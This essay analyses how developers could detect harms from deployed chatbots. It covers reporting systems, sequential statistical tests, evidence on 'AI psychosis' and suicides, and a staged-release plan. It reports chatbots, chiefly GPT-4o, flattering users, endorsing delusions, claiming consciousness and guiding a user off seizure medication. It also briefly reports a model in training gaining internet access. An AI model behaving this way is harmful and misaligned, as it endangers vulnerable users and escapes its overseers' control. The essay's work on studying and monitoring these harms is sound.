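Forecasts and detectors find only the harms that developers thought to define. In April 2025, an update led GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, to endorse conspiracy theories and encourage people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI had not caught the problem before release. Users posted examples online, and the company reversed the update about a week later. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) use this case in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* to argue for a permanent reporting system like VAERS, in which people describe bad experiences with a specific AI product and an administrator looks for patterns.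 They know of no such system in mainstream use for AI.

Social media posts revealed the fault in that case because it was widespread and often funny. As Dai and colleagues point out, a failure that affects a small group of users undramatically is unlikely to go viral. A lack of complaints on social media is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe.

Public incident databases have a different bias because they depend mostly on news coverage. The AI Incident Database held 1,200 incidents in October 2025, and the OECD's monitor has since collected more than 17,000 from news outlets. Entries also vary greatly in how many cases they cover. OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026) is a single AI-written entry that covers eight lawsuits, some involving suicides. Neither the number of entries nor the number of lawsuits measures how many people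 were harmed.

Rowe and colleagues' Reddit data come closer to ordinary experience. They include grief over discontinued AI companions and privacy breaches by AI agents, which news-based lists can miss. But the posts include fears as well as events, and Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male and American. The trends need particular care because the team chose the 1,000 forums with the highest share of posts about AI harm in May and June 2026, then traced them back to January 2025. Forums chosen for having a high share at the end of the period will tend to look as if their share had been rising.

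None of these sources has a denominator. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) names three things that can raise an incident count: more harm per use, more use, or more reporting of the same harm. If reports double in a year when the number of users also doubles, the number of reports per user is unchanged. If a lawsuit also made each victim twice as likely to come forward, the true rate of harm per user has halved.

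The disproportionality measures described earlier don't need a denominator, but analysts could apply them to chatbots only if one database held reports from several companies, sorted into the same categories.

### Testing which groups are over-represented

AI companies have one advantage over the managers of drug-report databases, because they know who is using the product, or at least which version is in use. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, use this kind of information in a sequential test. The test compares each group's share of the reports with its share of all users, and raises an alarm if the ratio is clearly above a preset value $\beta$.

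One version works like a series of bets. Suppose a group makes up 10 percent of users and $\beta$ is 2, so the test checks whether the group accounts for more than 20 percent of reports. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets on whether each new report will come from the group. With a full-sized bet, a report from the group multiplies the gambler's money by 1.8, and any other report multiplies it by 0.8. If the group's true share is 20 percent or less, the money does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches $K$ dollars is at most $1/K$. With 29 groups and an overall false-alarm limit of 10 percent, the alarm goes off at $290. If 60 percent of reports come from the group, reaching that amount takes about 22 reports. The real test adjusts the size of the bet based on earlier reports.

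The team ran the test on VAERS reports of myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination, in the order they arrived. With $\beta$ at 2, it flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on March 23, 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241, on May 8. With $\beta$ at 3, it flagged the young men on April 5. As in the Korean study, the researchers already knew which illness to examine. Myocarditis is also more common in young men without any vaccine, so part of their excess may have been unrelated to vaccination.

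A group may be over-represented in the reports because its members are more likely to report a harm. If the group's share of reports is $\beta$ times its share of users, and its members file at most $b$ times as many reports per actual harm as the average user, their risk is at least $\beta/b$ times the average. For example, if $\beta = 1.75$ and $b = 1.25$, their risk is at least 1.4 times the average. But $b$ is an assumption that can't be verified from the reports alone.

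A second experiment tested the effect of complaints from people who had not been harmed. The team simulated reports from 183,000 rejected mortgage applicants in 115 groups, looking for groups in which financially healthy applicants were refused unusually often. With $\beta$ at 1.2, the betting test needed 400 to 640 reports on average, depending on who complained, and the first group it flagged had about 1.7 times the average risk. With $\beta$ at 1.8, it needed between 4,600 and 16,400 reports. A quicker test, which relies on a large-sample approximation, did badly in one setting, where $\beta$ was 1.6 and the applicants with the worst finances complained most. The first groups it flagged there had an average relative risk of only 1.05.

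For a chatbot, the groups could be model versions. If a new version handles 20 percent of conversations but receives 45 percent of complaints, it is over-represented among complaints by a factor of 2.25. That comparison can still be misleading because OpenAI has redirected sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, so a safer model may receive more complaints about suicide because it gets the most distressed users.

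The test also compares groups only with one another. If an update doubled the risk for every user, no group's share of reports would change, so the test would not raise an alarm.

### Classifying incidents by epidemic phase

Abraham and colleagues propose giving up on exact rates for now. Health agencies had incomplete case counts during COVID-19 and still had to act, so they worked with broad phases such as acceleration and decline. The proposal adapts this to AI incidents:

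| Phase | Meaning |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has reported a case, which may only mean that nobody has looked |
| Rare occurrence | Scattered cases at a very low rate |
| Rapid expansion and unmitigated | Incidents are growing faster than use, without effective controls |
| Endemic and unmitigated | A steady, high rate |
| Endemic and mitigated | Incidents continue, but less often and less severely |
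| Rare and mitigated | Few, mild incidents, with controls that work |

Each phase would come with suggested responses, from early-warning monitoring to mandatory reporting and audits.

The team tried this on driverless cars, for which California requires companies to report collisions and miles driven. They compared those records with 75 incidents from the AI Incident Database over more than ten years. The database had no incidents in 57 percent of months, and reports arrived 170 days late on average. Even after correcting for delays, exposure and media attention, the team judged the statistical models inadequate on their own. They recommend that an expert panel declare the phase, using the models as one input.

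That is a sensible way to handle poor data, but the panel still needs a measure of use, because whether a harm is in rapid expansion depends on whether incidents are growing faster than use. For deepfakes, the team had to estimate use from the number of programmers who had bookmarked popular deepfake software on the code-sharing site GitHub. A similar estimate for chatbots would be much worse than the counts of users and messages that the companies already hold.

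A phase label can also sound more certain than the evidence behind it. In early 2026 the AI Incident Database said in a blog post that deepfake fraud was "now a default business model". Four days later, according to Abraham and colleagues, a Guardian headline said that such fraud was happening on an industrial scale and attributed the finding to a "study".

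## Chatbots, psychosis and suicide as a test case

Since 2025, news reports and lawsuits have described people who became psychotic or died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots, most often with ChatGPT running the GPT-4o model. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, usually involving delusions (fixed false beliefs) or hallucinations. The press calls these cases "AI psychosis", which is not a recognised diagnosis. Whether the cases are evidence of harm depends first on how many would have occurred among ChatGPT's users anyway.

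### The number of cases expected by chance

The expected count works as it did for RotaShield, with weeks of use in place of doses. A large meta-analysis put the rate of new psychotic disorders at 26.6 per 100,000 person-years (confidence interval 22.0 to 31.7). For 900 million weekly users, the expected number in one week is

$$E = 900{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{7}{365} \times \frac{26.6}{100{,}000} \approx 4{,}600$$

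The confidence interval for the rate gives a range from 3,800 to 5,500. The World Health Organization's estimate for suicide in 2021, 8.9 per 100,000 people, gives the second row of this table:

| | Rate per 100,000 a year | Expected per week | Expected per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| New psychotic disorders | 26.6 | 4,600 | 239,000 |
| Suicides | 8.9 | 1,500 | 80,000 |

These figures assume that ChatGPT's users have the same mix of ages and countries as the populations used to calculate the two rates, which is not quite true. Psychotic disorders most often begin in the late teens and twenties, when chatbot use is common. The global suicide rate includes small children, who almost never die by suicide and seldom have accounts. Both differences make the expected counts too low. Suicide rates also vary severalfold between countries, and at the American rate of about 14 per 100,000 the expected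 number of suicides would be 2,400 a week. But some people have several accounts, so 900 million users may be fewer than 900 million people. Better data could change the expected counts by perhaps a factor of two, but there would still be thousands of cases a week.

Most of these people will have used ChatGPT only for things like homework or recipes, so nobody would connect their illness with it. But if 1 percent of users have the long, absorbing conversations that appear in the reported cases, about 2,400 of them a year would still develop a psychotic disorder by chance. The true number is probably higher, because loneliness and lack of sleep may lead people both to psychosis and to talking with a chatbot all night.

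### The sceptics' case and the reply

The known cases are very few by comparison. A Wall Street Journal investigation, summarised by Digital Trends, linked at least seven suicides, one murder-suicide and one mass shooting in 2025 to extended ChatGPT conversations. Tens of thousands of ChatGPT's users would have died by suicide that year anyway. About 1 person in 250 has a psychotic disorder at any given time. At that rate, 3.6 million of ChatGPT's 900 million users would have one, which is several times the number who show possible signs of psychosis or mania each week by OpenAI's estimates.

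In Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026), John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who specialises in psychosis, says he expected a wave of patients when he began reading about AI psychosis, but it never came. He says that cases of AI setting off psychosis in a previously healthy person are very rare. He also notes that patients had delusions about radio and television long before chatbots, and that nobody concluded that television causes psychosis.

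The weakness in this argument is that the seven suicides are not an observed count in the sense used for vaccines. A death enters the list only if relatives find the conversations, suspect that they mattered, and reach a journalist or a lawyer. AstraZeneca's early clot figures, which missed most cases, had the same problem. If ChatGPT raised the suicide rate among its users by 1 percent, it would cause about 800 deaths a year, and fewer than one in a hundred of those could easily become public. The seven known deaths are compatible with ChatGPT causing 800 deaths a year and also with it causing none.

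People who suspect a real effect rely more on the pattern of the cases than on their number. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) describes patients with prominent delusions but few hallucinations and little disordered speech. The usual themes are a spiritual awakening, a conscious or godlike AI, and a romance with the AI that the user believes is mutual. Most cases start with everyday use, and the chatbot then affirms and elaborates on an unusual belief over many conversations.

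A distinctive pattern was decisive for AstraZeneca's vaccine, but the pattern in AI psychosis cases is weaker evidence. Doctors could measure low platelets without knowing whether the patient had been vaccinated. People call a case AI psychosis partly because of the chatbot's place in the delusion, so we would expect the cases to share that feature. Au Yeung and colleagues compiled their list of features from media and case reports, added some of their own, and say that nobody has validated it.

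The record of the chatbot's replies is more informative. A chatbot may agree with a user's delusion, whereas a television doesn't answer a viewer who believes it is sending messages. Researchers can test how often chatbots agree.

### How the models respond to delusions

Chatbots tend to agree with and flatter their users, a tendency called sycophancy. It comes partly from a training method in which people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model to favour the kinds of answers that were rated highly. Raters tend to prefer answers that match their own beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are true.

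For *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* (2026), Shen, Hamati and colleagues wrote 79 messages containing psychotic symptoms and 79 similar messages without them. In August 2025 they sent each message to three versions of ChatGPT. Clinicians who did not know which version had replied rated the 474 answers as completely, somewhat or not at all appropriate.

| Version | Odds ratio for a less appropriate answer to a psychotic message (95% interval) |
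|---|---|
| GPT-5 Auto (paid) | 9.1 (4.2 to 21) |
| GPT-4o (paid) | 14 (6.1 to 37) |
| Free version | 43 (18 to 113) |

All three versions handled psychotic messages much worse than ordinary ones. The intervals for GPT-5 and GPT-4o overlap widely, so these figures don't establish that GPT-5 was better. Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026) reported that GPT-5 gave less appropriate answers to psychotic messages at nine times the rate for ordinary ones, but nine is an odds ratio. If 10 percent of answers to ordinary messages were faulty, an odds ratio of nine would mean that 50 percent of answers to psychotic messages were faulty, which is five times the rate.

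Tests that use single messages can't reproduce a conversation that drifts over weeks. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) used real transcripts from 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. For each of 589 stretches of conversation, they gave each model the conversation up to one of the user's messages, recorded its reply, and repeated this for later messages. Another language model judged whether the replies showed any of 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or declaring love for the user.

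| Share of replies showing the behaviour | Original replies | GPT-4o, run again | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusional | 86% | 50% | 16% |
| Relational, such as romantic affinity | 67% | 36% | 11% |
| Sycophantic | 62% | 36% | about 21% |
| Facilitating harm | 12% | 7% | under 1% |

Comparing GPT-5.4's replies with the originals would exaggerate the improvement. The team chose these passages because they contained harmful replies, so almost any new replies would look better, including new ones from GPT-4o, which wrote most of the originals. It is fairer to compare GPT-5.4 with GPT-4o's new replies, and the delusional share was still more than two-thirds lower for GPT-5.4.

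Newer models were not always better. GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo, which scored 32 percent for delusional behaviour. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64 percent and one version of xAI's Grok 4.20 about 70 percent. Replies also got worse in longer conversations. When the team added 350 earlier messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30 to 41 percent. Company tests that use short conversations will therefore tend to understate the risk to the users who talk to a model most.

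The exact percentages are uncertain because the judging model agreed with human ratings only 78 percent of the time, and the 18 people who volunteered their transcripts may not represent everyone harmed. The users wrote their messages in reply to the original chatbot, so a newer model that would have calmed a user early on still receives the later, more extreme messages that GPT-4o's replies had helped to produce.

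Later models also did better in other tests. Digital Trends reports that researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, and that the non-profit laboratory Transluce found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce potentially delusional beliefs. Human raters in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) saw GPT-4o claim to be conscious and ask a user to "stay with me". GPT-5 challenged false beliefs more often, but sometimes began its correction with a phrase that seemed to validate them.

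There is thus good evidence that GPT-4o often confirmed delusions, that several other models did too, and that OpenAI's later models do so less. This evidence doesn't show whether such replies make people ill. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) sets out a rival account in which users would have become just as delusional whatever the chatbot had written. It also points out that contradicting a delusion, the obvious alternative to confirming it, often doesn't work either. Simulations can't settle whether the replies cause illness, because a simulated user cannot fall ill. *AI Psychosis* (2026), for example, pairs GPT-5 and two smaller models with simulated users to see whether delusional language grows during a conversation.

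### Searches of patients' records

Two hospital systems have looked for cases among their patients. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a search of the health records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in one region of Denmark for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". The search covered September 2022 to June 2025 and found 126 patients whose notes contained one of the words. Two researchers judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of them, including 11 with delusions, six with suicidal thoughts or self-harm and five with eating disorders. The notes of 32 patients described uses that might have helped, such as learning about their symptoms or relieving loneliness.

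Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the study, calls the 38 cases the tip of the iceberg, because nobody routinely asked patients about chatbots. He is probably right that staff missed many similar cases. But some or all of the 38 patients might have deteriorated in the same way without a chatbot, so 38 is not a minimum for the number of people harmed. The notes mentioned chatbots more often over time, which Østergaard attributes partly to growing awareness among staff.

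The region has about 1.4 million inhabitants, so at the usual rate roughly 1,000 of them would have developed a new psychotic disorder during the study period. Even if chatbots had caused all 11 cases of delusions, those cases would have added only about 1 percent to that number.

The American study had comparison groups. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026. They kept patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder whose notes mentioned AI, and sorted them into three groups:

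| What the notes described | Patients | In their first psychotic episode |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot use that worsened psychosis | 28 | 17 (61%) |
| AI in a delusion, but no documented chatbot use | 28 | 8 (29%) |
| Neutral use, such as finding recipes | 17 | 3 (18%) |

The second group shows that a delusion's theme reveals little about its cause. Half of the patients whose psychosis involved AI had no recorded chatbot use, although some may have used chatbots without telling their doctors.

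The high share of first episodes in the top row is the study's most interesting result. Co-author Julia Sheffield suggests in Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) that people in the early stages of psychosis are "hungry for answers" about strange new experiences and so are especially vulnerable to a chatbot. Early psychosis may also cause the heavy use, since someone who has stopped sleeping and become preoccupied with a hidden truth has the time and motive to talk to ChatGPT all night. Doctors may also ask patients more about recent behaviour during a first episode than after treating them for ten years.

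The raters classified the chatbot's role with a scheme that Torous and two co-authors had published. They judged that it had worsened existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 patients, had been the object of the delusion in six, and had set off psychosis in only three, who had previously been healthy. No clinical study has validated the scheme, and the raters had doctors' notes but not the chatbot conversations.

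Two of the study's comparisons are weaker than they look. Of the 28 cases, 24 (86 percent) came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. Bergson and colleagues note that this coincides with the model's documented sycophancy, but add that their design can't establish causation. Growth in use alone could explain the timing. If ChatGPT averaged 100 million weekly users before that date and 500 million afterwards, 87 percent of cases would fall in the later period even if every version carried the same risk. The team also writes that its prevalence of 0.013 percent converges with OpenAI's published figures. But the team's figure is a share of psychiatric patients over 40 months, while OpenAI's are shares of users in a week and of messages, so any agreement is a coincidence.

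Neither study compared chatbot users with similar people who didn't use chatbots. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) surveyed people only once about their risk of psychosis and their use of AI, so it cannot show which came first.

### A survey of readers and their friends

Records miss people who never see a psychiatrist. In 2025 the psychiatrist Scott Alexander asked readers of his blog whether anyone close to them had shown signs of AI psychosis, and published the results in Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis*. Readers didn't know the topic before they opened the survey, which reduced the risk that people with a story to tell would be more likely to answer. The 4,156 respondents reported 77 cases. Alexander assumed that each respondent knew about 150 people well enough to notice:

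$$\frac{77}{4{,}156\times 150} \approx \frac{1}{8{,}000}$$

He rounded this to 1 in 10,000 people a year. Of the 60 people he could classify as at least somewhat psychotic, 19 already had a psychotic illness, 19 had other major risk factors, and 16 had only adopted odd ideas. The other six had become fully psychotic with no known risk factor, so his strict estimate is 1 in 100,000 a year.

To check the method, Alexander also asked how many of these people were identical twins or were called Michael, and the answers came close to the known rates. But friends are less likely to know about someone's past breakdown than their name, so some of the six could have had a history the respondent didn't know about.

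Chance is a bigger problem, because about 166 of the 623,400 people would develop a new psychotic disorder in a year anyway. If 4 percent of those 166 happened to be using a chatbot heavily and had no risk factor that their friends knew of, they would account for all six strict cases. Alexander offers the figure only as an order-of-magnitude estimate, and it is a reasonable guess at how large the problem might be, but it does not show that chatbots cause any of it.

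### Individual patients and the GPT-4o lawsuits

The best evidence about individual patients comes from case reports whose authors could read the conversations. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. The chatbot encouraged the belief and reassured her that she was not crazy. She had also been sleeping badly and taking prescription stimulants, either of which can contribute to psychosis, so the chatbot would be a "possible" cause under the WHO-UMC criteria described earlier. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties with drug-induced mania. The chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice, but it more plausibly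 prolonged or worsened his episode than started it.

Lawsuits have produced many more transcripts. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT validated his most self-destructive thoughts. OpenAI denied responsibility and attributed the harm at least partly to Raine's misuse of ChatGPT, according to the Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. Four more wrongful death suits followed in November. Another suit alleges that ChatGPT intensified the mental health crisis of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself in August 2025. By October 2026, at least 13 suits alleged harm from GPT-4o.

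According to a suit filed in October, a 31-year-old woman with epilepsy died on February 12, 2026, after following a plan from GPT-4o to stop her seizure medicine. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the next day. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that, according to the complaint, the drug level in her body was one-fifth of the minimum needed for treatment, and that the medical examiner recorded sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. The causal chain is easier to check here than in cases of psychosis or suicide, because stopping such a medicine is known to raise the risk of seizures and the conversations should show who proposed stopping and who made the schedule. The main uncertainty is whether she would have stopped without the chatbot. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said that she had used a model it has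 since discontinued.

Allegations continued after GPT-4o was removed. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide on April 22, 2026, more than two months after the removal. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports his parents' claim that ChatGPT reinforced harmful ideas about death over three months and never alerted them, although he had asked it about ending his life 23 days before his death. His family sued about six months after he died. Because lawsuits can take this long to appear, counting them cannot yet show whether later models are safer, and publicity will meanwhile prompt more lawsuits over older cases. Eight American states have also sued OpenAI over alleged harm to users, including teenagers, according to Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026).

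An authentic transcript shows what a chatbot wrote, even without a court ruling, and some of the quoted replies are plainly dangerous. But lawyers choose the cases with the worst transcripts, and what families find after a death affects how they remember the weeks before it. Still, the transcripts and case reports together make it probable that chatbots have worsened some people's crises. The evidence that they have made previously healthy people psychotic is much weaker.

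### What national statistics could reveal

Suppose Alexander's strict estimate is right and chatbots cause one new psychotic disorder per 100,000 users a year. The rate among users would rise from 26.6 to 27.6, a relative risk of 1.038. For 80 percent power in a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, the excess has to be about 2.8 times the typical chance variation, which is $\sqrt{E}$:

$$0.0376\,E = 2.8\sqrt{E} \quad\Rightarrow\quad E = \left(\frac{2.8}{0.0376}\right)^2 \approx 5{,}500$$

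At the background rate, it would take 21 million person-years to observe 5,500 cases. (A one-sided test like those in the section on null results would need about 4,400 cases.) A study in Denmark, which has 6 million people, would need three and a half years of complete data even if every Dane used a chatbot. If only a third did, the excess in the whole population would be a third as large, so the study would need nine times as much data, or about 31 years.

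These figures wrongly assume that analysts know the background rate exactly and that it stays constant. HealthDay's *Incidence of psychotic disorders higher in more recent birth cohorts* (2026) reports that the rate of new psychotic disorders among people aged 14 to 20 in Ontario rose by 60 percent between 1997 and 2023. Nearly all of that period came before ChatGPT. The rise averages 1.8 percent a year, so in two years the trend alone would raise the rate by almost exactly as much as the supposed effect of chatbots.

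Suicide would be somewhat easier to study because it is less common than psychosis and death certificates record it more consistently. Detecting an excess of 1 per 100,000 would take about 7 million person-years of data, enough to expect about 620 suicides without the excess. But national suicide rates change from year to year for reasons unrelated to chatbots.

Even if national statistics show no increase in psychosis, chatbots could still be causing one case per 100,000 users a year, or 9,000 a year among ChatGPT users alone. A large effect would be much easier to detect. If a third of Danes used chatbots and this doubled their risk, Denmark would have about 530 extra cases a year on top of 1,600, an increase 13 times the typical chance variation. Torous's observation that there has been no wave of cases is useful evidence against an effect that large, but only weak evidence against a 4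 percent increase, which would mean just four more patients a year at a clinic that normally gets 100 new ones.

Population data therefore neither support nor exclude a small effect, and nobody has yet published a controlled study that could do either. Such a study would need to link records of chatbot use to medical records. Comparing each person with themselves at different times, as in the stroke studies, would control for lifelong vulnerability, but a week of sleepless chatting could still be the first symptom of the illness rather than its cause. To address this, researchers would have to know how each person slept and behaved before the heavy use began, or compare users the company had moved to a safer model with similar users it had not yet moved.

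## A monitoring and response plan for AI developers

Nobody has yet published a controlled study that settles whether chatbots cause psychosis or suicide, but a developer could run part of one with every release. It would give the new version to randomly chosen users, keep similar users on the old version, and compare the harms. The plan below combines that comparison with the methods from earlier sections, in the order a company would use them:

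1. List the harms of concern before release.
2. Fix case definitions, baselines, thresholds and responses in writing.
3. Release in stages, with a comparison group.
4. Test the counts sequentially.
5. Review cases by hand.
6. Name the people who can restrict the model or roll it back (return users to the previous version).
7. Publish counts with denominators.

### What to write down before release

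Past complaints, lawsuits and test failures suggest most of the harms to list, but deliberate misuse is harder to foresee. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), the methods for anticipating it are immature and most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

For each harm, the company records every choice that an analyst could otherwise make after seeing the cases. An entry might look like this invented one:

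| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Harm | The model endorses a user's delusion |
| Case definition | Two clinicians, who don't know which version replied, independently agree that it did |
| Unit | Users per week |
| Baseline | 2 per 100,000 users a week on the current version |
| Alarm threshold | Set for each stage of the release |
| First response | Stop adding users, check the detector, read the cases |
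| Who decides | The safety lead on duty, without further approval |

Some harms will not be on the monitoring list, and a small first stage of deployment gives staff a chance to notice them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. The model failed in new ways that existing tests had not caught, so OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures.

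### A staged release in numbers

Suppose the company moves users to the new version in four one-week stages. At the end of each stage, it tests all the cases so far. To keep the overall false-alarm probability to at most 5 percent, it allows each test a false-alarm probability of at most 1.25 percent. This method is simpler than MaxSPRT.

By the end of the third stage, the new version has had 10,000 + 100,000 + 1,000,000 = 1.11 million user-weeks of exposure. At the baseline rate, the expected count is

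$$1{,}110{,}000\times\frac{2}{100{,}000}\approx 22$$

| Stage | Users on the new version | Expected cases so far | Alarm threshold | False-alarm probability | Power if the rate doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 100,000 | 2.2 | 7 | 0.7% | 16% |
| 3 | 1 million | 22 | 34 | 1.2% | 95% |
| 4 | 10 million | 222 | 257 | 1.2% | over 99.9% |

A doubling would probably go unnoticed until the third stage, by which time the new version would have caused about 22 extra cases. If the company had released it to 900 million users at once, it would have caused about 18,000 extra cases a week, or 5,100 in the first two days. A tenfold increase would almost certainly raise an alarm by the second stage. A 25 percent increase would have a 14 percent chance of being detected at the third stage, but about a 90 percent chance at the fourth.

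These figures are calculated as if the baseline were exact, which is reasonable only if the comparison group is much larger than the group on the new version. If the groups are the same size, power at the third stage drops to roughly 70 percent. But a larger comparison group gives reviewers more flags to check. A detector with 99.9 percent specificity would wrongly flag about 1,100 users of the new version by the end of the third stage, and about 11,000 users in a comparison group ten times the size. Reviewers can read a random sample of the flags instead, but the estimates will be less precise.

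The company should assign users at random, because people who volunteer to try a new model differ from those who don't. Analysts should count each user under the version they were assigned. Otherwise, if the company's software redirects distressed users to a safer model, the new version's count will leave out the people most at risk.

A release in one-week stages can't reveal a harm that takes two months to develop, so the company should keep a small random group on the old version for longer. The stages are also unlikely to reveal an increase in rare outcomes such as suicide. At the global suicide rate, about 1.9 suicides would occur by chance during the first three stages. Even if the company learned of every death, it would have only a 9 percent chance of detecting a doubled rate at the third stage.

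### Three triggers for action

A count that crosses its threshold is one reason to act, but developers need separate rules for two other situations in which waiting for a statistical excess would be a mistake.

| Trigger | Evidence | First response |
|---|---|---|
| A rate above baseline | The count reaches the threshold for its stage | Stop adding users, check the detector, review the cases |
| An unusual pattern | A few cases share a rare and specific feature | Hold the release, write a case definition, search for more cases |
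| A single severe event | One credible report of something that must not happen twice | Stop first, then investigate |

The blood clots with low platelets after AstraZeneca's vaccine fit the second trigger. For a chatbot, the pattern might be that the model told three users in different countries to stop taking the same kind of medicine. Reviewers can define the pattern from those three conversations and then search logs they haven't read for more cases, so that they don't test the pattern on the cases that suggested it.

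The third trigger suits events such as a model escaping from its test environment. On September 20, 2026, a model in training gained limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

A rule for such events should specify what to do when nobody is sure. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes one that OpenAI announced in August. Monitoring tools alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity during training or testing. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they must pause the run. The rule will sometimes cause needless pauses. With one false alert a week, and staff clearing 90 percent of them in time, there would be about five a year. Under the decision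 rule given earlier, that is acceptable if the alternative is an irreversible harm.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model endorse users' delusions, had passed most but not all of its tests. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains why the company released it anyway.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model during training when users gave its answers a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

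Before release, OpenAI ran automated tests, had experts talk with the model, and gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions on different users. The automated tests generally looked good and the users seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI relied on the users' approval, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

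The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the damage, and on Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test had a comparison group but measured the wrong outcome. Sycophancy pleases people, so a more sycophantic model should score better on approval. Testing it on ten times as many users would only have made the misleading result more precise. The rollout also reached all users before anyone had studied the first ones, so it didn't work as a staged release.

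The testers' unease deserved more weight than it got. Suppose testers express unease about 10 percent of harmless updates and 60 percent of harmful ones, and 5 percent of updates are harmful. Their unease then raises the probability of harm from 5 to 24 percent. Delaying a personality change by a week inconveniences users very little, so a 24 percent chance of harm easily justifies waiting.

OpenAI promised to treat personality, deception and similar problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, sometimes let volunteers try a model before release, and announce even small updates with their known limitations. These promises leave the company to judge how much concern is enough to block a release. A written rule would be harder to override. For example, it could let two testers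 who independently raise the same concern delay a release until someone has read 200 conversations to check for it.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

A threshold can also fail in one person's case while every population count is normal. On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then died by suicide. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

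The Associated Press article *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026) reports that OpenAI's abuse detection identified the account in June 2025 for "furtherance of violent activities". The company considered telling the Canadian police, but its threshold for doing so was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. It found no credible or imminent planning, so it closed the account without telling anyone.

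In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that the company had since made its criteria more flexible. A user who poses a risk may never mention the target, the method and the timing. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the shooter's account to the police. The company had made the change "several months ago", but Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that it did not answer when asked for the date. The letter also disclosed that the shooter had a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching banned users had missed. OpenAI found it only after the shooter's name became public.

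No method for detecting a raised rate would have helped here, because one attacker among hundreds of millions of users does not change any rate. The question was what to do about one person, not whether the model was causing more violence than expected. The automated system worked, but the human decision that followed was a false negative.

If OpenAI's threshold for calling the police had been low enough to report the shooter, it would also have applied to everyone whose account looked as worrying. Suppose reviewers see 10,000 such accounts a year, and five of their owners will attack someone. Referring all of them would produce 1,999 mistaken referrals for each correct one. That would be worthwhile if a correct referral prevented more than about 2,000 times the harm that a mistaken one does. With several lives at stake, a correct referral could well prevent that much, but only if the police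 can act on the warning. The shooter already had a history of mental health contacts with the police, so a referral might not have prevented the attack.

OpenAI could provide the missing figures by applying its new criteria to every account it banned for violence in June 2025 and publishing how many it would now refer. Its statement that it would refer this one account is little evidence of where the new threshold lies, because a company that rewrites its criteria after an attack will naturally choose ones that the attacker's account would have met.

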